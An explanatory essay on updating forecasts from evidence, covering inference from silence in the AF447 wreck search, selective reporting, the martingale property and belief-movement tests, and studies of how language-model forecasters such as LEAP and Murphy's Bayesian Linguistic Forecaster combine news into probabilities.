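Silence is informative only to the extent that the forecaster would have heard something if the event were coming. In June 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, and two ships listened for a month for the beacons on its two flight recorders but heard nothing. Stone, Keller and colleagues later used this silence and other failed searches to map where the wreck might be (*Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, 2014).

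Stone and colleagues estimated that a ship in range had a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon, and that each of the two beacons had an 80% chance of surviving the crash. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 92% chance of hearing at least one. If they always survived or failed together, the chance was 72%. Stone and colleagues gave the second case three times the weight of the first, which made the combined chance 77%. They therefore multiplied the probability of every location in the searched area by 0.23, the chance of hearing neither beacon, and rescaled the map so that the total was 100% again.

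Searchers found the wreck in April 2011, within a week of starting from the new map, in the area already searched. A recovered beacon gave no signal when investigators connected it to a fully charged battery. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, remarked that the search would have failed if the analysts had ruled out the area because ships had already covered it.

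With an invented prior of 50% for the searched area, the silence lowers its probability to 19%. If a sonar search with a 90% detection rate then finds nothing outside that area, the probability rises to 70%. The chance that both beacons were dead also rises, from 16% before any search to 53% after both searches. Stone and colleagues had doubts about the beacons at the time and gave the investigators a second map that assumed the beacons had failed. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) says that one joint distribution over the location and the state of the beacons would have been better than two separate maps.

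They were more cautious about the search just after the crash, when aircraft and ships found no debris for almost six days. Such a long failure was unlikely according to their tables, so they allowed a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for some unknown reason. Each location therefore kept at least 70% of its weight before rescaling, even where the tables listed detection as certain. Forecasters could make a similar allowance when they are unsure whether news of a secret programme would ever reach them.

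The CIA's analysts had the same problem with political news. Schweitzer cited the Sherlock Holmes story in which the important clue is a dog that did not bark, and noted that journalists report events far more readily than non-events. When it seemed necessary, his office added a question to the list of items, to be answered under each hypothesis: "How likely is it that only these events would occur (and be seen)?"

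In an invented example, two hostile speeches, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, raise the forecast of an attack from 10% to 20%. But a month with no other warning sign has a probability of 20% if an attack is coming and 80% if it is not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.25. Including that ratio lowers the forecast to 6%, below the original 10%, even though both speeches were evidence of an attack.

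Fisk had analysts rate specific non-events in the September 1969 exercise, such as the absence of a call-up of Soviet reservists. When a forecast has a deadline, analysts also need to account for the time that has passed. One of the analysts started at 25%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack in September was equally likely to come in each of four weeks, and that an attack still to come had a 50% chance of producing a visible call-up in the first week. If no attack was coming, the chance of seeing no call-up was 90%. After a week with neither an attack nor a call-up, the likelihood ratio is (0.75 × 0.5)/0.9, or 0.42, and the forecast falls to 12%. An analyst who counted only the missing call-up, and not the week that had passed without an attack, would get 16%.

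### Selective reporting

The fact that a report was published is itself evidence. Nimark (2013), in *Man-Bites-Dog Business Cycles*, analyses news that is more likely to appear when the underlying event is more unusual. His example is a Bloomberg Television segment on the day's largest share price movements. If a company's shares make a big move on 1% of days, and the programme mentions the company on 60% of those days and on 1% of other days, then merely hearing the company's name raises the probability of a big move from 1% to 38%. If the programme leaves the company out, the probability falls to 0.4%.

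In Nimark's model, a noisy report of this kind can leave people less certain than they would have been without it. Suppose a quantity has a variance of 1 on days without a report and 4 on days with one, and the report's error has a variance of 2. After people read the report, the remaining variance is 1/(1/4 + 1/2), or 1.33, compared with 1 on a day without a report. The report's contents reduce the variance, but by less than its appearance raised it. Readers should also move their estimates further than they would for an equally precise statistic published every day. If reports appear on one day in ten, a reported value of 3 justifies an estimate of 2, while a daily statistic of 3 justifies only about 1.2.

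Nimark fitted the model to US data and estimated that a productivity change of the same size affected output more than eight times as much in some periods as in others. But the best fit came from a rival model in which volatility changed for outside reasons and the public signal appeared in every period, so he acknowledged that the mechanism may not be what drives the data.

Accurate reports can also mislead by being unrepresentative. Marginal Revolution's *Is there any way to blame business cycles on the media?* (2021) reproduces the abstract of a later paper by Chahrour, Nimark and Pitschner, in which coverage of a few newsworthy industries leads firms throughout the economy to hire too many or too few people. According to NordMedia Network's *Editorial Choices Can Impact the Amplitude of Business Cycles*, such reporting accounts for up to 20% of the cycles in GDP and 40% of those in unemployment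 in the model. These figures are upper limits from a model, so they are weak evidence about how much harm the news does.

Developers of a technology also choose what to publish, and a forecaster who ignores this can update in the wrong direction. Suppose an AI developer announces a large gain on one benchmark, and a reader initially gives a 50% probability that the new model is a real advance. A real advance has a 60% chance of producing a large gain on any given benchmark, and a minor update has a 30% chance. Taken at face value, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the forecast to 67%.

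Now suppose the reader knows that the developer ran five such tests, with independent results, and publishes every large gain. One announcement then means one large gain and four disappointments:

P(one gain in five | real advance) = 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ = 0.077

P(one gain in five | minor update) = 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴ = 0.360

The ratio is 0.21, and the forecast falls to 18%. The forecast depends on the developer's announcement policy. If the developer never announces more than one large gain, the reader learns only that there was at least one. The probability of at least one is 99% for a real advance and 83% for a minor update, so the forecast rises slightly, to 54%. A reader who considers the two policies equally likely should average the probabilities under each hypothesis before taking the ratio, which gives a forecast of 47%. Knowing how many tests the developer ran, and what it does with poor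 results, is more useful here than knowing the exact size of the published gain.

Selection can distort hazard rates in the same way. *ForesightFlow* (2026), which develops a measure of insider trading, fits its hazard rates to past markets in which the event happened before the deadline. A forecaster should not use such a rate for an open question, because the sample leaves out every case in which the deadline passed and nothing happened. If an event has a constant hazard and a 40% chance of happening within twelve months, the cases in which it happens in time take 5.5 months on average. Using 1/5.5 as the monthly hazard would raise the estimated chance from 40% to 89%.

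## Testing a series of updates for predictable error

Most of the corrections for overlap, age and selective reporting depend on guesses about correlations, hazards and sources. Checking a record of past forecasts requires none of these guesses. If the forecasts were sound, nobody could have used them to predict whether the next one would be, on average, higher or lower than the latest.

### The martingale property

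The martingale property says that the expected value of tomorrow's probability, judged today, equals today's probability. Suppose exactly one of several possible items of evidence E will arrive. To get the expected posterior, we weight each possible posterior by the chance of the evidence that would lead to it:

expected posterior = sum over E of P(E) × P(H | E)

= sum over E of P(H and E) = P(H)

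The last step works because if H is true, it must be true together with exactly one of the items.

Suppose the forecast for an event is 20%, and a piece of evidence has a 60% chance of appearing if the event is coming and a 20% chance if it is not. Overall, the evidence has a 28% chance of appearing. If it appears, the forecast rises to 43%. If it does not, the forecast falls to 11%. The average updated forecast, weighted by these chances, is 0.28 × 43% + 0.72 × 11%, or 20%.

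Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% therefore can't consistently expect to put it at 10% next year. Any good reason for expecting that is a reason to say 10% now. The property also limits the chance of a large rise. The chance that a forecast ever reaches some higher level is at most the current forecast divided by that level, because otherwise the average later forecast would exceed the current one even if every other path fell to zero. A person at 5% should see at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 10% and a 10% chance of ever reaching 50%.

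The direction of the next change can still be predictable. If the hazard is constant and the forecast is 40% for the next twelve months, there is a 77% chance that the event won't happen in the first six months and the forecast will fall to 23%. There is a 23% chance that it will happen and the forecast will rise to 100%. The average of these two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is still 40%, so a forecaster who expects to lower the forecast in most months may be doing nothing wrong.

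The estimated risk of an AI catastrophe can instead be likely to rise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance that someone builds a very powerful AI system by 2040, and a 10% chance that such a system would cause a catastrophe. The risk today is 8%. It will probably rise to 10% as the system gets closer, but there is a 20% chance that progress stalls and the risk drops to zero. The likely rise is only 2 percentage points, so this reasoning doesn't justify estimating 8% today while expecting to estimate 40% later.

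Many people become more worried about AI whenever a company releases a more capable model. That makes sense if the model is better than they expected. If they expected a model this good, they learned little from its release and should have been worried earlier. They may not have been because a system they could only imagine didn't feel real enough. Imagining using the AI systems they expect in 2030 can help. Anyone who would be much more worried after using those systems should either raise their forecast of the risk now or explain why that reaction would be excessive.

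These tests don't justify sticking to an old forecast. If someone forecast 0.5% last year and the evidence now supports 10%, the right forecast is 10%. A sound forecast of 0.5% would have had at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 10%, so last year's forecast was probably too low.

### A budget for movement

The property also limits how often a forecast can swing back and forth. A forecast of 20% has at most a 50% chance of reaching 40%, and a forecast of 40% has at most a 75% chance of returning to 20%. The chance of five such round trips is at most 0.7%.

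Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, extend this idea to changes of any size. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at certainty. If p is the current forecast and q is the next one, algebra gives

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

When a forecast moves from p to q, (p − q)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q). The left side is the movement in that step minus the fall in uncertainty. On the right, 2p − 1 is already known before the update, and the martingale property makes the expected value of p − q zero. Expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty, at every step and in total. If the forecaster eventually learns the outcome, the final uncertainty is zero, so the expected total movement is p(1 −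 p), where p is the first forecast.

One of Augenblick and Rabin's examples is a forecast that two fair coins will both land heads. It starts at 25%. Half the time, the first coin lands tails and the forecast drops to 0%, for a movement of 1/16. Otherwise, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

This gives each forecast a budget. A forecast that starts at 10% has a budget of 0.09, enough for 900 moves of one percentage point (0.01² each) or 36 moves of five points. A move twice as large uses four times as much of the budget.

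| First forecast | Budget | One-point moves | Five-point moves | Ten-point moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 900 | 36 | 9 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 1,600 | 64 | 16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 2,500 | 100 | 25 |

These are averages, and a single path can differ greatly from them. If a forecast stays at 10% until the outcome is known, its movement is 0.01 when the event does not happen and 0.81 when it does.

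The comparison also works for questions that are still open. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a voter whose forecast of a Republican victory goes from 35% to 54%, then 78%, then 44%. The movement totals 0.21, but uncertainty rises slightly, from 0.23 to 0.25. The voter has changed her mind a great deal without becoming any surer. This would be a bad sign if it happened on many questions.

### What the data showed

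In three datasets, Augenblick and Rabin divided total movement by the total fall in uncertainty. Sound updating should give a ratio of 1 on average.

The first set came from the Good Judgment Project's tournament, with about 593,000 forecasts by 3,408 people on 291 geopolitical events. The ratio was 1.20, so the forecasts moved 20% too much. Random reporting errors also add movement, but to explain this result they would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for forecasts near 50%, which seems too large. Excess movement was also a fairly stable trait. Among people who made more forecasts than average, its correlation between the first and second halves of a year was 0.71.

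The second set came from FanGraphs, a website that estimates each baseball team's chance of winning after every play. Over 11,753 games, the ratio was 0.93, meaning the estimates moved slightly too little. The algorithm uses results from similar situations in earlier seasons, and Augenblick and Rabin suggest that those situations may now lead to victory more or less often than they did then.

Prices on Betfair, a betting exchange, had a ratio of 1.05 across some 286,000 sporting events, and 1.01 without the smallest trades. Opposite errors may be cancelling out in this near-perfect average, since Augenblick and Rabin mention clear overreaction in earlier periods and underreaction in later ones.

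### Causes of too much and too little movement

Overreaction produces excess movement. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, a forecaster receives twenty independent signals, each right 75% of the time, and then learns the outcome. Multiplying every log likelihood ratio by 1.25 gives 27% too much movement, and multiplying by 0.75 gives 27% too little. Tempering independent evidence is therefore an error that this test can detect. A forecaster who forgets old evidence, keeping only three-quarters of the previous log-odds at each step, moves 2.4 times as much as expected.

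Double counting, which Augenblick and Rabin did not examine, should look like overreaction because it doubles a report's log likelihood ratio. Suppose a forecaster at 20% sees the same report in two newspapers and counts it twice. The report is right 80% of the time. If it says "yes", the forecast should rise to 50% but goes to 80%, and if it says "no", the forecast should fall to 6% but goes to 1.5%. The average forecast after the report is 27%, not 20%, which breaks the martingale property. By the time the outcome is known, the expected movement is 0.29, compared with 0.16 if the forecaster had counted the report once.

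The ratio doesn't show which of these causes led to the excess movement. A dated list of the reasons for each change would help, because a forecaster who double counts evidence will make many of the excess moves after old news is repeated.

Too little movement suggests that the forecaster saw the evidence but gave it too little weight, or gave the earlier forecast too much. Someone who never reads the news can still pass the test, because all of their forecast's movement comes when the outcome is known. The test measures how well people use the evidence they take in, so it can't show whether they looked for enough.

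*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. The same forecaster can therefore make both errors. This may help explain how tournament forecasters who followed frequent minor news could change their forecasts too much, while laboratory subjects with strong evidence updated too little.

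A calibration check can miss errors that the movement test finds. A forecaster who judges each day's signal correctly but forgets all the earlier ones can be perfectly calibrated, because events given a 75% chance happen 75% of the time. But the forecast will never settle, and its movement will far exceed its budget.

### Why one history proves little

Under sound updating, a forecast that starts at 50% has an average total movement of 0.25, measured as the sum of its squared changes. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the movement has less than a 5% chance of exceeding 2.07, and their numerical work suggests that the true 5% threshold is about 1.31. Reaching 1.31 would take about 130 moves of ten points, compared with 25 for the average. Few real forecasts change that often, so a single forecast's history will hardly ever show that someone moves too much.

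It is even harder to show from one history that a forecaster moves too little. Suppose a minister has a 50% chance of getting through the year without a scandal, and the daily risk is constant. If there is no scandal, the forecast rises from 50% to 100% in 365 small steps, and the total movement, measured as the sum of the squared daily changes, is only about 0.0007. A forecaster who updates correctly will have this history half the time.

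Lucky and unlucky paths average out over many questions. The test of a record therefore adds up the squared changes on every question, including the last change to 0% or 100%, and divides the total by the sum of the budgets. Here is an invented record of three questions.

| Forecasts and outcome | Movement | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 15%, 5%, did not happen | 0.015 | 0.09 |
| 50%, 70%, 40%, 60%, happened | 0.330 | 0.25 |
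| 30%, 20%, 35%, did not happen | 0.155 | 0.21 |
| Total | 0.500 | 0.55 |

The ratio is 0.91, but three questions are far too few to draw a conclusion from it. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their standard statistical test only when total movement is at least 3. On average, that takes 12 questions with forecasts that start at 50%, or 34 with forecasts that start at 10%.

Even then, the test will often miss a moderate error. In simulations with a forecaster who multiplied every log likelihood ratio by 1.2, the test detected the overreaction in 10% of samples with 10 questions, 23% with 30 and 62% with 100. The questions also need to be reasonably independent. Forecasts on thirty questions about the same war may all jump on the same morning, in which case they provide much less evidence than forecasts on thirty unrelated questions.

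### Small, frequent updates

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied how 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters updated on 481 questions. The average forecaster made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points at a time. People who made small, frequent changes had an average Brier score of 0.146, compared with 0.216 for those who made large, infrequent changes.

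Making small changes and updating often seem to help for different reasons. Forecasters who made small changes were already more accurate on their first forecast, so they had less to correct. Frequent updaters started no better than others but ended up more accurate, and they read more of the news that the platform linked to. Forecasters who re-entered the same number scored slightly worse, even though doing so took extra effort.

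Shrinking everyone's changes can make forecasts less accurate. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with every change reduced by 30%, the Brier scores of the final forecasts got up to 4% worse. Making the changes 20% to 30% larger improved the scores by 0.3%, which suggests that people were underreacting slightly.

But when Atanasov and colleagues applied the movement test, they found too much movement on average. Only people who made small changes had movement close to the budget. A poor first forecast could explain both results. Suppose someone starts at 5% when the right forecast is 20%. The budget is only 0.05, but going straight from 5% to the outcome produces an expected movement of 0.18. Larger updates would also improve this person's forecast by moving it further from its bad starting point.

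### One-point changes in forecasts of AI risk

In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Kwa applied the budget to the probability that AI destroys humanity. If this probability starts at 50% and moves one point at a time until it reaches 0% or 100%, it will make 2,500 moves on average. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is almost five moves a week. Kwa expected fewer in practice because some of the movement will come in large jumps. He still thought an ideal market price might move by a point in about half of all weeks.

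Lawrence, a commenter, objected that the result depends on how the evidence arrives. Suppose a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening, is equally likely in every week of the decade, and gives no warning. The forecast then falls by only about 0.1 of a point in a typical week and makes a large move only if the catastrophe happens. This pattern satisfies the martingale property, as 2,500 small moves would. Lawrence also pointed out that an average can be far from what usually happens. A forecast of 1% makes 99 one-point moves on average, but half the time its first move takes it to zero and ends the process.

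Other commenters asked why beliefs should follow a random walk, and expected long quiet periods between bursts of news. Kwa replied that stock prices also move in bursts, yet the S&P 500 often moves 1% in a week and 10% only a couple of times a decade. The comparison shows that frequent small changes can coexist with rare large ones, but evidence about AI risk may not arrive in the same way.

Kwa and Lawrence eventually agreed that some reasonable models imply a one-point change in most weeks and others don't, and that nobody should aim for a particular number of updates. Kwa supported frequent small changes with a second-hand claim that superforecasters move by 1 or 2 points every week. Atanasov and colleagues' data don't support this claim, since superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and moved by 11 points on average.

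The budget is more useful for spotting too much movement. One commenter's estimate of the risk often moved by 5 points within one to three weeks. Starting from 50%, the budget allows an average of 100 such moves, or ten a year if the answer arrives in ten years. A move every one to three weeks would be 17 to 52 a year. The commenter attributed most of these changes to further thought about old evidence. That may be true, but further thought should not keep moving a forecast up and down indefinitely.

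### Tests of language models

Researchers have also asked whether language models update like Bayesians when they learn from examples in a prompt. According to *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025), Falck and colleagues concluded in 2024 that they do not, while another group found that models could update roughly correctly after seeing many coin flips. He and colleagues tested what happens when a model reasons at length about a realistic question.

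They had a second language model read the answer and assign a probability to the view expressed at the beginning and another to the view at the end. Across many questions, they then fitted a straight line:

change in probability = intercept + M × initial probability

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which should be zero on average if the martingale property holds. A positive score means that the model tends to become more confident in whatever it leaned towards at the start, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. For example, if M is 0.1 and forecasts of 50% don't change on average, forecasts of 80% will rise to 83% and forecasts of 20% will fall to 17%.

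He and colleagues tried this on forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, on debates about values from an internet forum, and on whether a conference would accept a paper. They found entrenchment across models, topics and prompts, especially strong in forecasting. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 4, and newer ones may behave differently.

Errors in reading the initial probability can't easily explain a positive slope. If the second model reads that probability as higher than it was, the measured change will be too low, which pushes the slope below zero. He and colleagues also found that higher scores went with worse Brier scores, which suggests that much of the added confidence was unjustified. This counts against the more innocent explanation that the models start out too cautious and reason their way to justified confidence.

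Updating can be unsound even when the slope is zero. If a model added ten points to every forecast, the slope would be zero and the error would appear only in the intercept. If the fitted line crosses zero near 50%, a positive slope also implies that the forecasts move too little for how much uncertainty falls. The language models would then be making the opposite error from the human forecasters in Augenblick and Rabin's data, whose forecasts tended to drift back towards 50%.

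## Language models that read news and update forecasts

A study by He and colleagues found that language models tend to reason their way to more confidence in whatever they leaned towards at the start. One way to prevent this is to have the model only judge each news item separately, and to use a formula to combine the judgements into a forecast, as in the system Edwards designed for human analysts in the 1960s. The usual alternative is to put all the evidence in one prompt and ask the model for a probability.

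### One call with all the news

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compared changes in language models' forecasts with changes in the crowd forecast on Metaculus. They assembled 1,613 pairs, each matching a yes-or-no question with a later news item. Each model rated the event's likelihood from 1 to 10 as of the day the question opened, and again as of the day of the news, with the headline in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues judged the models against the crowd's change over the same period, not the eventual outcome, because a sound update can move a forecast away from what later happens.

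The models' changes matched the direction of the crowd's (up, down or none) in only 22% to 35% of cases, and Yuan and colleagues found the models' changes too small overall. When they asked the models directly which way the news should move the forecast, the best model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time. The models were apparently better at judging the direction of a change than at expressing it through two separate ratings.

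Giving the three models every news item since the question opened, rather than only the latest, did not consistently improve their agreement with the crowd. Agreement barely changed for the smallest model and fell from 35% to 32% and from 34% to 30% for the other two. The longer list should have brought the models closer to the crowd, which had responded to all the news in that period. The two larger models more often changed their forecasts when the crowd had not changed its own. This would happen if the models counted each retelling of the same news as new evidence, or if the list included many irrelevant articles.

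These models had only 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so current leading systems may behave quite differently. The test's ten-point scale also can't register a change of three percentage points. A program chose each article for its similarity to a forecaster's comment, so some articles may have been unrelated to the crowd's change. Yuan and colleagues also converted the crowd's probabilities with a formula that turns 100% into 73%, which makes their comparisons of confidence hard to interpret.

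### How LEAP combines separate judgements

*LEAP* starts from a fixed set of evidence that a search has already collected, and first sets a prior. If the quantity, such as a share price, has a reliable history, LEAP calculates the prior from that history. Otherwise, it prompts the model for a base rate without including any evidence, or uses a cautious, even prior. If the prompt included the evidence, the formula would count it twice.

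LEAP then makes a separate call for each item. The prompt contains the question and that item, but not the other items or the current forecast. The model labels how strongly the item supports or opposes each possible answer, and a fixed table turns the labels into likelihoods. For example, if several answers can be true at once, strong support means the item has a probability of 85% if an answer is true and 15% if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 5.7. For a numerical question, the model extracts a value, and fixed rules set its standard deviation from details such as the source's quality and age. LEAP repeats each call and weakens the likelihoods if the replies differ.

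Each reply also names the item's original source. LEAP groups items with matching source names and keeps one from each group. For a yes-or-no question, the formula then is

log-odds = prior log-odds + η × (w₁ ln LR₁ + w₂ ln LR₂ + …)

The weights w depend on the type of evidence and range from 0.05 to 1.5. The tempering factor η applies to every item and defaults to 1, which adds no further discount.

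LEAP removes one item at a time and recalculates the forecast to measure what each item contributed. One question asked which cathedral matched a list of clues. A single call to the model gave 85% to the wrong answer, Christ Church, while LEAP gave 54% to the right one, St Canice's. Removing an item about grave slabs lowered that 54% by 25 points, and removing a search result about Christ Church raised it by 25 points.

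These contributions don't generally add up to the total change. Suppose a forecast starts at 50% and two items each have a likelihood ratio of 9. Together they raise it to 98.8%, but removing either one leaves it at 90%, so each appears to contribute only 8.8 points. On the log-odds scale, each contributes 2.2 and the total is 4.4, so that scale is better for judging how much an item mattered.

The record can also reveal double counting. In a forecast of Apple's highest share price on a day in January 2026, LEAP calculated a prior from seven recent daily highs and centred it on $250.74. One of the evidence items was the previous daily high, also $250.74. The formula treated this price as new information, and it contributed a fifth of the final precision. Without it, the standard deviation would have been $6.40 instead of $5.70. Grouping by source did not catch the double counting because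 it compares the items only with each other, not with the prior.

### LEAP's results

The benchmark has 347 questions, but only 157 come from FutureX, a collection of questions about future events. The rest are search puzzles with known answers. LEAP and the single call received the same evidence for each question.

| Model | Right answers, single call | Right answers, LEAP | Brier score, single call | Brier score, LEAP |
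|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62% | 64% | 0.231 | 0.237 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63% | 65% | 0.233 | 0.234 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 61% | 0.264 | 0.252 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 65% | 69% | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Grok 4.20 Fast | 63% | 71% | 0.297 | 0.192 |

LEAP gave more correct answers with all five models, but clearly improved the Brier score with only three. On FutureX's composite score, which runs from 0 to 1, the gains ranged from 0.036 to 0.181. These Brier scores average the squared error over all the possible answers to a question, so giving four answers equal probability would score 0.19. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing the two designs than for judging how good either one is.

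To find out which parts of the method mattered, *LEAP* tested variants on 60 of the questions with GPT-5.4 mini.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Single call | 0.269 |
| Single call with LEAP's prior | 0.251 |
| Average of two such calls | 0.250 |
| LEAP | 0.206 |
| LEAP without the prior | 0.281 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | 0.230 |
| LEAP without repeated judgements | 0.222 |
| LEAP with η = 0.5 | 0.217 |
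| LEAP with η = 2 | 0.214 |

The prior mattered most, and without it LEAP did worse than the single call. But the prior explains only part of LEAP's advantage, because giving the same prior to the single call closed just over a quarter of the gap. Grouping by source removed less than one item per question on average but improved the score by 0.024. The full method processed about twice as much text as a single call, but the version without repeated judgements processed about as much as a single call and still scored much better.

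The smaller differences are unreliable because the test had only 60 questions. LEAP still did better without the search puzzles, scoring 0.214 on the FutureX questions alone, compared with 0.284 for the single call. Across all 60 questions, LEAP also reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 18 percentage points to 9.

### Murphy's written belief state

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes Kevin Murphy's Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, in which the language model makes every update itself. The model searches for evidence in up to ten steps. At each step it writes a "belief state" with a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and open questions. It chooses the next search in the same reply. Murphy calls the process Bayesian only in a loose sense, since no formula connects one probability to the next.

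One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the forecast started at 50% and fell to 5% when the model read that attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65% when the model found President Trump's executive order and read that Google Maps had changed its label. It stayed there through several searches, then dropped to 28% in the final answer. Murphy attributes the drop to the model finally combining evidence it had already found that WorldAtlas used static, manually edited maps. The website did not make the change in time, so the late correction improved the forecast, but a Bayesian would have lowered the probability as each piece of evidence appeared.

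Murphy reports results on the Brier Index, which Kucinskas and colleagues proposed in 2026:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √mean Brier score)

A perfect forecaster gets an index of 100, someone who always says 50% gets 50, and someone who is always certain and wrong gets 0. A mean Brier score of 0.09 corresponds to an index of 70.

On 400 ForecastBench questions, the forecaster scored 73.3 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A simple rule scored 69.9 by using the crowd's forecast where there was one and a base rate elsewhere. On the questions with a crowd forecast, the forecaster's 2.3-point advantage could easily be due to chance.

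Murphy also ran the forecaster without the written belief state. Adding the belief state raised the index by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 with Gemini 3 Flash, but made no clear difference with GPT-5.4. In another test, the model scored 75.1 when it kept only its latest belief state and the newest search result, and 72.7 when it kept the full history. This difference could also be due to chance, but there is no evidence here that keeping the older search results helped.

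### Averaging repeated runs

Two runs of the same model can find different evidence and end with different forecasts, so Murphy usually averages five. The benefit follows from a simple identity:

average Brier score of the runs = Brier score of their average + variance of the runs

In the WorldAtlas example, the five runs averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average forecast scored 0.32, and a run picked at random would have scored about 0.04 worse on average. The run that ended at 28% scored 0.08, so the best run can easily score better than the average forecast, but nobody knows in advance which run will be best.

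The gain from averaging depends on how much the runs differ. On questions with a crowd forecast, Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had a typical standard deviation of 9 points without the belief state and 3 points with it. Compared with a single run, averaging improves the expected score by about 0.009 in the first case and 0.001 in the second. Averaging can't remove an error that all the runs share, such as the repeated misreadings in Bara's experiment.

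Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities is safer if a run fails and the system records 50% for it. If four runs give 95% and a fifth fails, the average probability is 86%, while averaging the log-odds gives 91%.

### The replay on 80 questions

Murphy then tested whether an explicit formula could do better than the written updates. For 80 questions, he fed the same sequence of search results into Bayes' rule. Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical each batch of results would be if the answer were yes and, in a separate call, if it were no. The likelihood ratio was

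LR = (rating if yes + 0.5) / (rating if no + 0.5)

For example, ratings of 8 and 5 give a ratio of 8.5/5.5, or about 1.5. Adding 0.5 to each rating prevents a rating of zero from making the ratio zero or infinite. Murphy also asked for the log ratio directly, but the answers were exaggerated and often had the wrong sign.

The formula multiplied the sum of the log ratios by a tempering factor and added the result to the prior log-odds. Murphy tried several factors and reported the best one for each version.

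| Method | Best tempering factor | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Written updates | | 70.4 |
| Prior alone | | 63.1 |
| Formula, each batch rated alone | 0.05 | 63.1 |
| Formula, given all earlier batches | 0 | 63.1 |
| Formula, given the belief state's notes | 0.35 | 64.9 |
| Formula, using summaries and given earlier summaries | 0.20 | 65.2 |
| Formula, using summaries and given earlier summaries and the notes | 0.35 | 65.7 |

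The prior had a Brier score of 0.136, the best formula 0.117 and the written updates 0.088, so the best formula achieved about two-fifths of the written updates' improvement over the prior. That fraction may be too high, because Murphy chose the tempering factor on the same 80 questions. The best formula also used the evidence notes from the written belief state, though not its probability. Those notes may not have helped, since their effect on the Brier score was small enough to be due to chance.

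### Why the best tempering factor was so low

A factor of 0.35 reduces a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1.5. Overlapping evidence is one reason to discount ratios like this, but other problems also lower the best factor, so it would be a mistake to infer the correlation between batches from the factor alone. For ten equally correlated batches, the formula for the effective number of items would give a correlation of 0.21, but this attributes the whole discount to overlap.

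Overlap between the batches can't explain the lowest factors in the table. The forecaster took at most ten steps, so even if every batch had been an exact copy of the first, the right factor would have been at least 0.1. But the best factors were 0.05 when the model rated each batch alone and 0 when it also had all the earlier batches.

Overlap is an even less likely explanation for the versions that included earlier evidence. By the chain rule, correct likelihood ratios that already account for the earlier items need no tempering, so their best factor would be 1. The prompt instructed the model to judge only what the new evidence added, but the model may not have done so.

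Badly elicited likelihood ratios need tempering even if the evidence is independent. As an invented example, suppose the correct log ratios vary around zero and the model adds random errors with twice their variance. The best linear estimate of the correct log ratio is then one-third of the model's figure. The model's ratings may also be consistently wrong, because they may reflect how typical a news story seems rather than how probable it is.

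The prior can overlap with the evidence too. On questions with a crowd forecast, Murphy used that forecast as the prior, and the crowd had probably read much of the same news. If the crowd had already accounted for everything in the search results, the right factor would be 0, even if the model rated the results perfectly. The factor of 0.35 therefore reflects overlap between items, overlap with the prior and errors in the ratings, so we can't recover a correlation from it.

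### Why LEAP succeeded and Murphy's formula did not

LEAP's formula beat a language model that read all the evidence in a single call and combined it itself. Murphy's formula lost to a language model forecaster that combined the evidence by revising written notes over as many as ten steps. The two results are compatible because the studies compared their formulas with different methods. LEAP's formula might also lose to the forecaster that revises notes, but neither study tested this.

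The evidence also differed. LEAP used at most six items per question and kept only one per source. Murphy's formula required a single ratio for each batch of search results, which averaged about 7,600 characters and could contain repeated stories and conflicting reports. Replacing the batches with short summaries improved the formula's results only slightly.

LEAP also had more safeguards against bad likelihoods. It used fixed values for each label, capped some of them, weakened judgements that varied between calls, and discounted additional items that favoured the same answer. Its best tempering factor of 1 was applied after these discounts, so it doesn't contradict Murphy's 0.35. Murphy's factor was the only discount on his ratios apart from the limits of the rating scale.

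Murphy's formula probably had a worse starting point than the written forecaster on many questions. Without a crowd forecast, the formula started at 50%, although some ForecastBench questions have base rates close to zero, such as whether a vaccine for a certain disease will soon exist. The written forecaster could use general knowledge to start lower, but the formula only had ratings of the evidence. LEAP's own test without a prior shows how much a poor starting point can worsen forecasts. Part of the gap may also come from the models, because Murphy used Gemini 3 Flash for the ratings but mostly used the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro for the written forecaster.

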